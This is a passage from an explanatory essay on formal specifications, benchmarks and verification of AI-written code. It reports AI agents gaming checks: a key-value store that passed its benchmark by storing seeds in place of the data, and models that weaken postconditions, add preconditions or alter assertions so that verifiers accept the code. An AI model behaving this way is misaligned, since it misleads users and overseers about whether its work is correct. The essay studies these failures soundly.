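*SysMoBench* offers newer evidence, although it is not a controlled comparison. TLA+ has a strict grammar in which programmers type operators as plain text. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote mathematical symbols such as ∩ and ∀ instead, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often mixed in Python syntax. By 2026, models had largely stopped making such mistakes, as the near-perfect syntax scores show. Habits that affect what a specification says, rather than its syntax, have lasted longer. For example, Sonnet had ZooKeeper's source code, which defines exactly how a server treats a message from a later round, but its specification described different behavior.

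The errors here resemble textbook models, which suggests habit, though a language model might also misread complicated code for other reasons. Cheng and colleagues also saw language models imitate classic TLA+ specifications and leave out what was specific to the system. Making the model work through the code helped somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4's conformance score on Etcd rose from 7.7% to 15.4% when an agent had it translate the code statement by statement.

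### A database that stored no data

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents received a description of the hardware, the expected workload and the properties the store must have. They wrote, tested and revised a complete program over many rounds. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store became about six times faster. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, looked at the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data.

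The benchmark computed each test value from the key and a small seed. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever the benchmark requested it. Every answer was right, so the program passed its tests without storing any values. In an example specification from the paper, 250 million values of 100 bytes each would take 25 GB, far more than the 8 GB memory budget, while 250 million seeds take only 4 GB.

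*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two omissions. Nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious. The tests also used predictable values, unlike real data. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) concludes from this that agents lack much of the context that experienced employees take for granted.

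Trying to prove an ordinary postcondition, that a read returns the last value written for every key and value, would have exposed this shortcut. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-byte values and only 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte seeds, so no program can recover every value from a seed, and a verifier would reject the attempt. The shortcut passed the tests because they covered only values that a seed could produce. The failure was therefore partly due to the tests, not just to an unwritten convention.

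In another of the group's cases, whether the program was acceptable depended entirely on which keys it was meant to handle. The test data came from a caching system at Meta, and the keys were whole numbers with almost no gaps between them. The agent used each key directly as a position in an array, without the usual step of spreading keys out. This was fast, but with text keys or widely spaced numbers, different keys would land in the same position and the store would silently return wrong results. Liu and colleagues class this as a hack. They add that if the store will only ever receive closely spaced whole numbers, the specification should say so, which would make the design a legitimate optimisation.

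The agent found the shortcut by search, trying one design after another and keeping what raised the score. The fluency analogy does not explain these failures, because hardly any database code in a model's training data throws the data away, and a model writing from habit would have produced a store that kept its data. Habits supply many conventions by default, but enough pressure to improve a number can override them. Conversation has no close counterpart, because speakers do not try thousands of odd sentences to see which ones a listener will accept.

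A model can also add unwanted requirements out of habit. Krentsel and colleagues give hypothetical examples of an agent that silently drops duplicate refund requests and one that deletes database entries after 30 days. Either rule might be sensible on another project.

### Code that passes its tests and fails review

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, apply conventions every time they review a patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares their judgements with automatic test results. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and a model solves an issue if its patch passes the project's tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by AI agents, without telling them whether a person or a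 model wrote each one.

Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. With the same adjustment, the models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests.

Not every rejection was about conventions. Some patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which means the tests were too weak. Others worked, but the maintainers objected to the quality of the code, which was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's standards. Quality failures became more prominent as models improved. Claude 4 Opus got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its failures were due to quality alone.

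The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. At a 68% acceptance rate, maintainers reject about a third of the patches that their own projects once accepted, so what counts as acceptable varies between reviewers or over time, and no specification could match all of their verdicts.

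Some maintainers have since tried to write their criteria down. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that tests whether a maintainer would merge a patch. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building tasks. For each task, a maintainer of the project wrote a scoring guide with six headings, including correct behaviour and the risk of breaking something that already works.

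Unwritten rules matter for security too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a *logic bug* as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. If a customer can read other people's invoices by changing a number in a web address, nothing crashes, so the usual automatic tools don't detect the problem. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) gives the example of a rule that each voter may vote only once. Such a rule is specific to one program, so general tools have no default check for it.

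Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest ones worked best. One would expect this if models had already learned many unwritten rules from examples and needed little help to apply them. But they may still break those rules when they write code, especially under pressure to make it faster.

### Whether anyone could write it all down

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that putting the missing conventions into the specification can never fully succeed. In Naur's view, the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which Naur called their theory, rather than the program text. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, why each part of the code is the way it is, and how to fit in a change that nobody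 foresaw.

Naur's main example is a compiler that one group wrote and another had to extend. The second group had the full documentation, the annotated source code and personal advice from the first. It still often proposed patches that ignored facilities the design already offered and would have spoiled the compiler's structure. The first group spotted this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the design. Naur concluded that documents cannot convey the theory, and that a program is in effect dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up.

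Krentsel and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. People can often judge a particular behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement, an idea they take partly from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. People also discover what they want by watching a program run. A manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund. Training a model to predict people's judgements would not solve this problem either, since two such models could agree on every past case and disagree about the next one.

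Krentsel and colleagues concede that some intentions can be stated completely when the task has clear limits. An adder for 8-bit numbers must output (*x* + *y*) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, and that specification is complete if nobody wants anything else from the adder. The exception is narrow, because heat, timing and power consumption would each need their own requirements.

People can usually write down a particular convention once they have noticed it. Liu and colleagues asked an agent for a store with an "8 GB memory budget". The agent's first workable program used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test starting. The specification's author had assumed that any reasonable program would leave some memory free. When the researchers added a field for spare memory to the specification, the same agent left about 15% free.

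An agent can also read more than Naur's programmers could, going through an entire repository and its history in an afternoon, and Specula's results show how much it can recover that way. Yet the second group in Naur's example also had the source code. Code shows what a system does, but often not why, or whether anyone intended it. An agent can learn from ZooKeeper's code that a new vote replaces the old one. But if a store discards its oldest entries when memory runs low, the code may not show whether users rely on that or have never noticed it.

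Naur therefore seems right that no list of conventions will ever be complete, because new situations raise questions that nobody has considered. But a specification only has to include the conventions that a plausible implementation might break, and people have several ways to find those.

### Ways to bring conventions out

An agent can look for conventions in existing code. In an Anthropic project presented at a 2025 workshop, an agent inferred properties from function names, comments, documentation and type annotations, then wrote *property-based tests* for them. Such a test states a property that should hold for a whole class of inputs, and a tool generates the inputs. For instance, running a function called `remove_duplicates` on its own output should change nothing. The method depends on names having their usual meanings, so it can go wrong in the same unusual cases where a model's habits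 do.

Recorded traces correct for this, because they show what the system does whatever its functions are called, but they cover only what happened during recording. In one SysMoBench run, the traces contained no example of a certain way of acquiring an Asterinas lock, so they provided no evidence for or against that part of the specification. Collecting traces also takes time. Adding Etcd to the benchmark took one researcher four days, most of it spent inserting the code that records events. Traces also don't distinguish bugs from intended behavior, so a specification that matches every trace may describe a bug.

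For new software, the conventions may exist only in people's minds, and someone has to ask about them. ClarifyGPT, a system that Mu and colleagues published in 2024, has a model write several programs for the same request and runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the request is probably ambiguous, and the model asks the user about the difference. If the request is to sort emails by sender, for example, two programs might order one sender's emails differently, and the model would ask how to handle ties. The method misses an unwanted assumption that all the programs share, because their outputs then agree.

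People who cannot state a rule may still recognise a violation, so Krentsel and colleagues recommend showing them prototypes and collecting examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, including boundary cases. They also suggest that reviewers look for programs that meet the written requirements but defeat their purpose.

Liu and colleagues automated part of that search. Every few rounds, a separate agent inspects the latest program for violations of unstated assumptions and writes new tests to catch them. This can find many problems, but Krentsel and colleagues warn that reviewing agents working from the same incomplete documents may overlook the same things. Experts know things that aren't in those documents, but their time is scarce and they need a sign of where to look. The reviewer who discovered that the database stored no data investigated because a sixfold gain seemed too good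 to be true, and a 10% gain might not have raised suspicion.

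## Checking that a formal specification says what was meant

No proof can show that a specification matches the intent, so people can only collect evidence, mostly by comparing the inputs and outputs it accepts with the ones they want.

### Sound and complete specifications

Agarwal and colleagues define faithfulness by comparing *I*, the set of input–output pairs (*x*, *y*) that the intent allows, with *F*, the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is *sound* if it allows only intended pairs (*F* ⊆ *I*) and *complete* if it allows every intended pair (*I* ⊆ *F*). A faithful specification is both, so *F* = *I*.

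An unsound postcondition makes a specification too weak, and an incomplete one makes it too strong. For preconditions, the effect is reversed. A precondition is sound if it accepts only intended inputs and complete if it accepts all of them. An unsound precondition requires the program to handle inputs that nobody meant it to handle, so the specification is too strong and correct code may fail verification. An incomplete precondition lets the program do anything on the intended inputs it leaves out, so the specification is too weak.

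The paper illustrates this with a function that searches a sorted array for a number *k*. The function should return the leftmost position of *k*, counting from 0, or −1 if *k* is absent. Four specifications each get one thing wrong, and a different test case exposes each fault:

- An incomplete precondition requires every element to be greater than the one before. It rejects the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, which is sorted and therefore valid.
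- An unsound precondition checks only that the array has the stated length. It accepts the unsorted array 3, 2, 3.
- An incomplete postcondition requires the result to be a position where *k* occurs. If *k* is 24 and the array is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it rejects the right answer, −1.
- An unsound postcondition accepts any position where *k* occurs. If *k* is 20, it accepts position 3 in the same array, although the leftmost 20 is at position 1.

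The incomplete precondition would let a wrong program through. If no number repeats, any position of *k* is the leftmost, so a verifier could accept an ordinary binary search that stops at the first match. On the array with three 20s, that search checks the middle element first and returns 2 instead of 1. With the unsound precondition, no binary search could pass, because binary search can miss numbers in an unsorted array, but a slow program that checks every element could. No program can satisfy the incomplete postcondition, since an absent number has no position to return.

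### How well models write specifications

Agarwal and colleagues measured how often models write faithful specifications, using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each problem, an agent read the English description and wrote a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. The agent had documentation, a worked example and three sample test cases, and could run Verus repeatedly within a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes.

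The researchers wanted to run each specification on many more test cases, but Verus specifications normally can't be run. They are formulas for the verifier to reason about, and a phrase such as "for every integer" has no direct equivalent in a program that must finish. The researchers extended a Verus feature that compiles a specification into a Rust function returning true or false, as long as each "for every" covers a limited range.

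The website's own tests provide valid inputs and correct outputs, which a faithful specification accepts. Good examples of what a specification should reject are harder to find, so the researchers used "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break one another's solutions. A successful hack provides a wrong output from a real program, and a hack that the website refuses for violating the problem's rules provides an invalid input. The average problem had about 158 cases to accept and 76 to reject.

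Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Even on the easiest problems, Gemini failed about one time in ten. The cases that specifications had to reject lowered some models' scores considerably. Without them, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77%. Its results also varied between runs. In three attempts at every problem, it succeeded at least once on 76% of them but all three times on only 35%.

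These models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better. But a specification can pass a couple of hundred tests and still be wrong, so the scores may overstate how well these models did.

### Solving a problem without being able to state it

GPT-5.3 Codex could often solve problems that it failed to specify formally. Of the 187 such problems for which researchers could fairly test its Python code, the code was correct for 153 (82%).

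One reason is that a program only has to find an acceptable answer, while a specification has to define what makes an answer acceptable. For example, one problem asks for the whole numbers from *l* to *r* to be split into pairs whose members have no common factor greater than 1. A program can pair each number with the next without testing for common factors, because consecutive numbers never share a factor greater than 1. The specification has to state the condition itself, and GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one that only required the numbers in a pair not to be both even. This accepts the pair 3 and 6, even though both are divisible by 3.

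A program can also rely on facts about its input without stating them. In another problem, the program must find a point shared by at least *n* − 1 of *n* rectangles, and the input is guaranteed to have one. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini both left this guarantee out of the precondition. A program that relies on it would work on every valid input, but nobody could prove the program correct against the models' specifications, which also cover rectangles that do not overlap at all.

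Errors are also harder to notice in a specification than in a program. In a third problem, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio *P*²/*S*, where *P* is the perimeter and *S* the area. GPT-5.3 Codex defined a function for comparing these ratios but never used it, so its specification accepted any rectangle. A program with the same omission would soon print a wrong answer. But the agent's three sample cases were all ones the specification should accept, so they did not reveal that it accepted too much.

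Models can also make a specification too complicated. For a problem about counting the grid points inside a set of circles, Gemini wrote a long postcondition about unions of intervals that rejected correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a correct specification that counted the points column by column.

A model that rereads its own specification will catch many of these mistakes but not all. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed the tests (26%). It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed.

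### Errors in specifications that people wrote

Researchers often judge a model's specification by comparing it with one that a person wrote. CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark, does this with 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a reference specification in Lean. A model writes its own specification from the description and must prove that specification equivalent to the reference. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no model completed all these steps for more than one problem.

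*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the evaluation with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Many of the equivalence proofs failed, and the agents usually argued that the reference was at fault. The resulting audit lists arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. The CLEVER team reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

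In 48 of the 80, the person who wrote the reference had misused Lean's notation. The most common mistake, with 15 cases, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list if the list is not empty. The condition "the list is not empty and the result is its largest number" is false for an empty list, whatever the program returns. Another 12 cases were missing parentheses. Lean parses "*A* and *B* implies *C*" as "(*A* and *B*) implies *C*". If *A* is the requirement that the result have the right length, a result of the wrong length makes "*A* and *B*" false, so the whole statement is true. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0, which also caused errors. In 21 other cases, the reference described a different task from the English text.

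For 13 more problems, the reference matched one reasonable reading of the description, but there was at least one other. Such ambiguities are easy to overlook. For example, one CLEVER problem asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't make clear whether a month may have a single digit.

Four problems had faults in parts the models could not change. One involved the Collatz sequence, in which each step halves an even number or triples an odd one and adds 1. Proving the program correct would have required proving the Collatz conjecture, which is that the sequence always reaches 1.

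### Why equivalence to a reference is a flawed test

If the reference is wrong, a faithful specification cannot be equivalent to it. Over several runs, Claude wrote specifications that seemed to be valid readings of the description for 159 of the 161 problems, but it could prove only 67 of these specifications equivalent to the reference. The agents judged validity themselves, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its reasoning reliable.

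Ambiguity causes failures even when the reference is right. To address this, Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of the 105 problems where it had failed to match the reference in its previous run. Claude produced 290 specifications, but only 15 were equivalent to a reference.

A proof of equivalence can also succeed when both specifications are useless. CLEVER's theorem has the form

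∀*f*. (∀*x*. *P*(*f*, *x*)) ↔ (∀*x*. *Q*(*f*, *x*)).

The theorem is that a program *f* satisfies the first specification on every input exactly when it satisfies the second on every input. If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides are false for every *f*, so the theorem holds. An impossible specification for sorting would therefore be equivalent to an impossible specification for finding square roots. Claude proved two equivalences that were vacuous in this way. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each of them.

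Proving programs correct does not reliably find bad references either. Claude wrote programs that provably met 34 of the 81 specifications with a faulty reference or supporting definition. It could see the specification while writing the program, so it could satisfy whatever the specification required.

The audit shows that models do better on CLEVER than its own scoring rule indicates. Under that rule, the best agent completed 59 problems. Claude proved its programs correct against the references without faults for 90% of problems, and GPT-5.4 did so for 92%. When each agent worked from its own valid specification, Claude completed 96% of the feasible problems, GPT-5.4 90% and Kimi 75%. Most of CLEVER's remaining difficulty for these agents therefore came from its references and its scoring.

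### Specifications that copy faulty code

A model can also write a specification from existing code as well as the requirements. This makes verification easier because the specification can describe what the code already does, including its bugs, which verification will then miss.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on C programs from programming contests, using the Frama-C verifier. For 500 correct programs, Frama-C accepted 22.7% of the specifications that models wrote from the code alone, but only 18.5% when the models also read the requirements. One program uses the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1 to count the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern that starts as one cell and grows outward by a layer at each step. GPT-5.5, shown only the code, copied the formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C accepted it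 immediately. When it also had the description, it defined the count step by step, as *c*(1) = 1 and *c*(*n*) = *c*(*n* − 1) + 4(*n* − 1). This specification is closer to the requirement, but it did not pass because the verifier could not do the induction needed to show that the formula agrees with it.

The researchers then gave the models 903 faulty programs and their requirements, without mentioning the faults. A faithful specification should make verification of such a program fail. Each of the three models wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. Depending on the model, 27 to 48 specifications matched the program's faulty behaviour, so the verifier accepted a wrong program. Another 6 to 35 passed because they were too weak to detect the fault. Most of the rest were invalid, wrong in some other way or impossible to classify.

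Only 3% to 5% of the programs got a specification that matches the fault, but this is the most harmful result because it turns a bug into a requirement. It was more common for simple code. GPT-5.4-mini wrote such a specification for 17 of the 72 faulty programs with no branches or loops. Verification of complicated programs usually fails for other reasons before a copied fault can pass.

The researchers ran the models with reasoning mode off, so current agents may do considerably better. They also classified the specifications automatically, and the resulting labels agreed only moderately with human labels.

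Feedback from the verifier may not help an agent write specifications. If the code is correct, the agent can treat a failed proof as a sign that something needs repair, but if the code is faulty, the failure may be the right result. Wang, Chen and colleagues had models first work out the expected behaviour from the requirements, then revise their specifications over several rounds. A model also judged when to stop, so that a good specification could be kept even if the proof failed. The revisions helped two of the models on faulty code, but the number of faithful specifications GPT-5.5 produced fell from 256 to 251.

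A sensible precaution is to write the precondition and postcondition before the model sees the code, and to let it read the code only when it writes the loop invariants. The verifier needs these invariants, and they depend on the code. When models saw only the requirements and the function's name and types, Frama-C could verify just 9% of the correct programs.

### Checking for impossible and empty conditions

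Some faults in a specification can be found without examples or a reference. If no input can satisfy the precondition, a verifier will accept any code with any postcondition, because there is no input on which the code could fail. For example, if a function requires a number that is greater than 5 and less than 3, the verifier will accept even the postcondition "the result is both 0 and 1". In a long specification, the two conflicting conditions may be far apart, and neither may look wrong. A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is vacuously true for the same reason.

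An easy check is to produce one input that meets the precondition, or to use the verifier to try to prove that no such input exists. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this check, and another for postconditions that are always true, to 7,081 results that Verus had accepted. Models, many of them now outdated, had written the specifications and proofs for 762 programming tasks. Together, the two checks flagged only 104 results.

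That low figure does not mean the other specifications were good. One, for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection, had a postcondition that required the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9] and still satisfy the postcondition. The specification rules out many wrong answers, so it is not vacuous, but it is too weak. Only 42.3% of the accepted results passed every check in the study, which also included test cases and comparison with a reference.

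### Running a specification on examples

Test cases are better at finding such faults, since a single example with the output [9] can expose the missing condition. In *VerusEval*, test cases flagged 23.6% of the results that Verus accepted.

To find out what test cases miss, Wang, Jiang and colleagues took specifications that matched their references and made 943 altered versions, each with one condition changed. The tests detected 81.8% of the changes. They caught nearly every precondition that had been made too strict, because such preconditions rejected some ordinary input. They were less reliable at detecting deleted conditions. In one task, the precondition required a number *N* to be positive and an array to have length *N*. The tests missed the deletion of the first requirement because every invalid input also had an array of the wrong length. A good set of tests therefore needs inputs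 that violate one condition and satisfy all the others.

The tests caught none of the 72 postconditions that had become stricter. All the correct outputs in the tests came from one program, and that program happened to satisfy the stricter conditions. Similarly, if every example of sorting came from a stable sort, the tests could not show that a specification wrongly forbids unstable sorts. Outputs from several independent programs would help, which is another advantage of using contest data.

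Existing tests are easy to run, but somebody has to know the right answers, and the specification has to be executable. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Coins, a method that avoids the second requirement by having a model try to prove in Rocq that a specification accepts each right output. A successful proof is conclusive, but a failed attempt may mean only that the model could not find a proof. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest score for writing specifications, 28.05%, but even with specifications written by experts, it completed the proofs for all the right outputs on only 30.5% of problems. Its low score may therefore reflect weak proving as much as weak specifications.

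### Altering the code and looking for counterexamples

Coins gets its wrong outputs by *mutation*. A tool makes a small change to a correct program, such as replacing one operator with another, and runs the result. If the output differs from the original program's, a good specification should reject it. Yang and colleagues collected ten such outputs for each of 164 problems.

Mutation takes little effort and needs no expert, but it can only show that a specification is too weak. It also tends to produce errors that resemble typing mistakes, while Codeforces hacks expose errors in people's reasoning. The original program also has to be correct, because a mutation may accidentally fix a faulty program, and the method would then treat the right answer as a wrong one.

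A tool can also search for counterexamples by generating inputs and outputs at random. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier study that did this for CLEVER's specifications found 18 faulty problems, 16 of them with postconditions that were too weak. The agents in the later audit found many more, because they could compare the specification with the English description and construct a counterexample where the two differed. However, agents sometimes mistake a different reading for an error. GPT-5.4 flagged 8 of the 80 problems that the audit considered free of such faults, and 5 of those 8 had several reasonable readings.

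### Writing the specification twice

The CLEVER audit succeeded largely because it had two specifications for the same problem. An agent that tries to prove them equivalent has to address every difference between them. This may be why the audit found so many faults, while a model that only read the specifications in the Codeforces study missed a quarter of the bad ones.

The method cannot detect a mistake that both specifications share. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini both left out the promise about overlapping rectangles, so comparing their preconditions would not have revealed the omission. On CLEVER, GPT-5.4 twice wrote a specification with the same error as the reference and proved the two equivalent. Different people or models are less likely to make the same mistake, but they may all misread the same misleading description.

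When two specifications differ, someone still has to work out which is wrong, and agreement among several models can be a clue. In *VerusEval*, one reference specification for a function that finds the smallest number in an array did not require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted specifications, from five models, did require it, and 10 of them were equivalent to the reference once that condition was added. The researchers used patterns like this and checks for vacuous conditions to select 61 suspicious references, and reviewers judged 36 of them probably defective. Because these references were chosen for looking suspicious, the result does not indicate how common such defects are.

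A second specification from a model is inexpensive. In the CLEVER audit, Claude's attempts cost a median of $0.25 for a specification or program and $1.17 for a proof. Human specifications are far more expensive. Experts spent several person-weeks writing and reviewing the 164 for Coins. For larger specifications, it may be too hard to prove that the two specifications are equivalent, and a failed attempt does not show that they differ.

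### Asking the user

Only the user can settle what they intended, and for most users the easiest way is to give examples of what should happen in particular cases.

*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) uses such examples while a specification is still incomplete. A model first writes the top level, describing the missing parts in English, and then formalises those parts one by one. After each step, an automatic solver checks whether the missing parts could still be filled in so that the specification agrees with the user's examples.

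In one problem, a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column of a grid, and the program must decide whether a single bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to place it. The description does not specify whether rows and columns start at 0 or 1. Suppose the model assumes 0, so that a valid row *x* in a grid with *n* rows satisfies 0 ≤ *x* < *n*. The user's example has a grid with a single cell and gives the answer as row 1, column 1. That would require 1 < 1, so the solver rejects the definition before the model has written anything about walls. On programming exercises, Expecto produced 1.2 to 2.8 times as many correct specifications as methods that ask a model to write the whole specification at once.

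A few examples leave many possible misunderstandings undetected, and each additional example takes some of the user's time, so it is worth choosing them carefully. A system can look for an input that two specifications treat differently and ask the user about it, as ClarifyGPT does with programs. A user who has never seen Lean can still decide whether a program should accept 3-1-2026 as a date.

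## Asking a model to turn a specification into code

Once people have a specification they trust, they can ask a model for a program that satisfies it. A specification defines what counts as a right answer but usually leaves out how to find one, so writing the program usually takes more than restating the specification in another language, though people often call the task translation.

### A specification gives no method

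Smith's factoring problem, once repaired, fits on one line: given a number *n* that is not prime, find whole numbers *p* and *q*, both greater than 1, such that *p* × *q* = *n*. A program that satisfies this specification needs a factoring algorithm, but the specification contains no hint of one. The simplest algorithm divides *n* by 2, 3, 4 and so on until the remainder is 0. For 91, it stops at 7 and returns 7 and 13. It never has to go past √*n*, because the smaller factor cannot be larger than that. But if *n* is the product of two 1,024-bit primes, √*n* has more than 300 digits and the search would never finish in practice. Faster algorithms exist, but much of the internet's encryption relies on nobody having one fast enough for such numbers.

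A C program already contains an algorithm, which the compiler re-expresses as machine instructions. The compiler may reorder steps or choose where to keep each value, but if the C program factors by trial division, so will the machine code. A model that receives only a specification has to choose or invent the algorithm, so its job is closer to programming than to translation. The length of a specification is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to satisfy. Factoring is harder to do than to specify, but Agarwal and colleagues found many problems that were easier to solve than to specify.

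### What makes a compiler trustworthy

Ordinary compilers make mistakes too. CompCert's manual cites a team that spent two and a half years testing C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler the team tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

CompCert, the verified C compiler, has a theorem that rules this out. As CompCert's *Context and motivations* puts it in plainer terms, if the compiler produces code *C* from a source program *S* without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of *C* is one of the possible behaviours of *S*. Observable behaviour covers what the program reads and writes and whether and how it stops. It excludes time and memory use, so the theorem doesn't protect against timing leaks.

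The proof covers every possible source program. CompCert's developers split it into 15 parts, one for each stage of compilation, and used induction on the structure of programs. To show that *a* + *b* compiles correctly, for example, they assume that *a* and *b* do and reason only about the addition. The proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms but leaves out parts such as the assembler and linker. The team that tested the other compilers ran tests on CompCert for about six years of processor time and, as of early 2011, could not make it produce wrong code.

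Even this theorem depends on a specification. *DafnyCert* (2026), a paper on detecting weak specifications, mentions that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor did not limit the size of a number stored inside an instruction. A real instruction has a fixed number of bits for this value, so the proof could not rule out instructions with values too large to fit.

No such theorem covers a language model. The equivalent claim would be that every program the model produces from a formal specification satisfies that specification, which is false because models sometimes produce programs that don't. A model has only learned probabilities, not a separate rule for addition that someone could prove things about, and a likely program isn't necessarily correct. If the request is in English, nobody can state the theorem, because English has no formal semantics.

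In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025), Zhang, Gao and colleagues used models as compilers, asking them to turn 20 small C programs, such as matrix multiplication and image rotation, into assembly code. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded 28% to 35% of the time, depending on the processor. Most errors were invalid assembly code, which fails at once, and only about 3% of errors were programs that ran to the end and gave a wrong result. The C code already specified the method, so the models failed at translation alone. These models date from 2024, and current ones probably do far better.

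### Likely programs and lost clauses

A model may write the usual program for a problem instead of the specified one. *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2024) shows this with programs that GPT-4 and Copilot wrote to find the square root of *N*. Both programs repeatedly halve an interval that should contain the root, starting with the interval from 0 to *N*. This works for numbers above 1, but the square root of 0.25 is 0.5, outside the interval from 0 to 0.25. After being told that the upper bound was wrong for *N* below 1, GPT-4 switched to another method. The new program never finished for some inputs, such as 5, because rounding left it stuck at a number whose square was still slightly too large.

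A model may also leave out part of a long specification. Suppose an access-control system has a table of rules and a clause stating that a denial overrides a permission. A program without that clause still gives the right answer whenever the rules agree, so nobody may notice the omission until two rules conflict. Realistic specifications contain many details that a model could leave out. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median specification has 16 lines in a collection of mostly textbook programs, but 117 lines in a collection based on changes to real Python projects.

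When a model writes its own formal contract (a precondition and postcondition) before the code, it can leave out requirements and still pass verification. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), Kimi-K2.7-Code's Rust programs passed verification as often with its own contracts as with contracts the researchers supplied. But the model's contracts covered far fewer of the requirements. When success also required covering them, the model scored 34 percentage points lower with its own contracts.

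### Changing the specification to fit the code

A model can make a verifier easier to satisfy by changing the specification. According to Ma and colleagues, it can weaken a postcondition, strengthen a precondition, or add an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. Suppose a function must return the first position of *x* in an array, or the array's length if *x* is absent. If a model adds the precondition that the array is empty, a program that always returns 0 will pass.

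*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such changes. It gave 15 open-weight model configurations C programs containing assertions and asked for the annotations that Frama-C would need to prove those assertions. The models had to return the whole program with the original code and assertions unchanged. Between 9% and 73% of the outputs altered the code or the assertions, depending on the model and the set of programs. Excluding these outputs lowered the success rate by about a fifth on average.

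Some of these changes were harmless. One program asserted that every element of an array was 0, and a model rewrote the assertion to allow element *i* to be 1 if *i* was above about 16 million. The array had fewer than 100,000 elements, so both versions meant the same thing, but the model avoided having to prove that. On the newer programs, reasoning before answering cut Qwen3-32B's rate of changes from 73% to 18% but raised GLM-4.6's from 20% to 31%.

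Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, looked for such changes by hand. VeriFast is a verifier suited to programs that manipulate memory, and it needs many annotations. They prepared three versions of each of 303 C functions. The first described the intended behaviour in English, the second had a formal contract, and the third had a fuller one with details such as limits on integers. Three models added annotations to every version, producing 2,727 outputs.

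VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the outputs. The rate was 24.6% for the English descriptions, 29.5% for the formal contracts and 39.9% for the fuller contracts. The models changed what the code did, or stopped it compiling, in 9.0% of outputs. They kept the meaning of the contract in 87%, strengthened it in 5%, weakened it in 4% and changed it in some other way in 3%. All but 2 of the 116 weakened contracts came from the English descriptions. Part of that difference may reflect the reviewers' judgement, since they often disagreed about what the English meant. But the difference suggests that a model is much less likely to weaken a contract that someone has already written formally.

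The low verification rate is weaker evidence about today's models, because the newest model in the study was Gemini 2.5 Pro and each model had one attempt with no feedback. Fan and colleagues also examined 1,652 errors in detail and attributed 94% to the verifier's syntax and its particular way of reasoning about memory, and only 6% to faults of logic.

### Small errors over many steps

Small error rates compound over a long program. If a program takes 100 steps to write and each step is independently right 99% of the time, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%.

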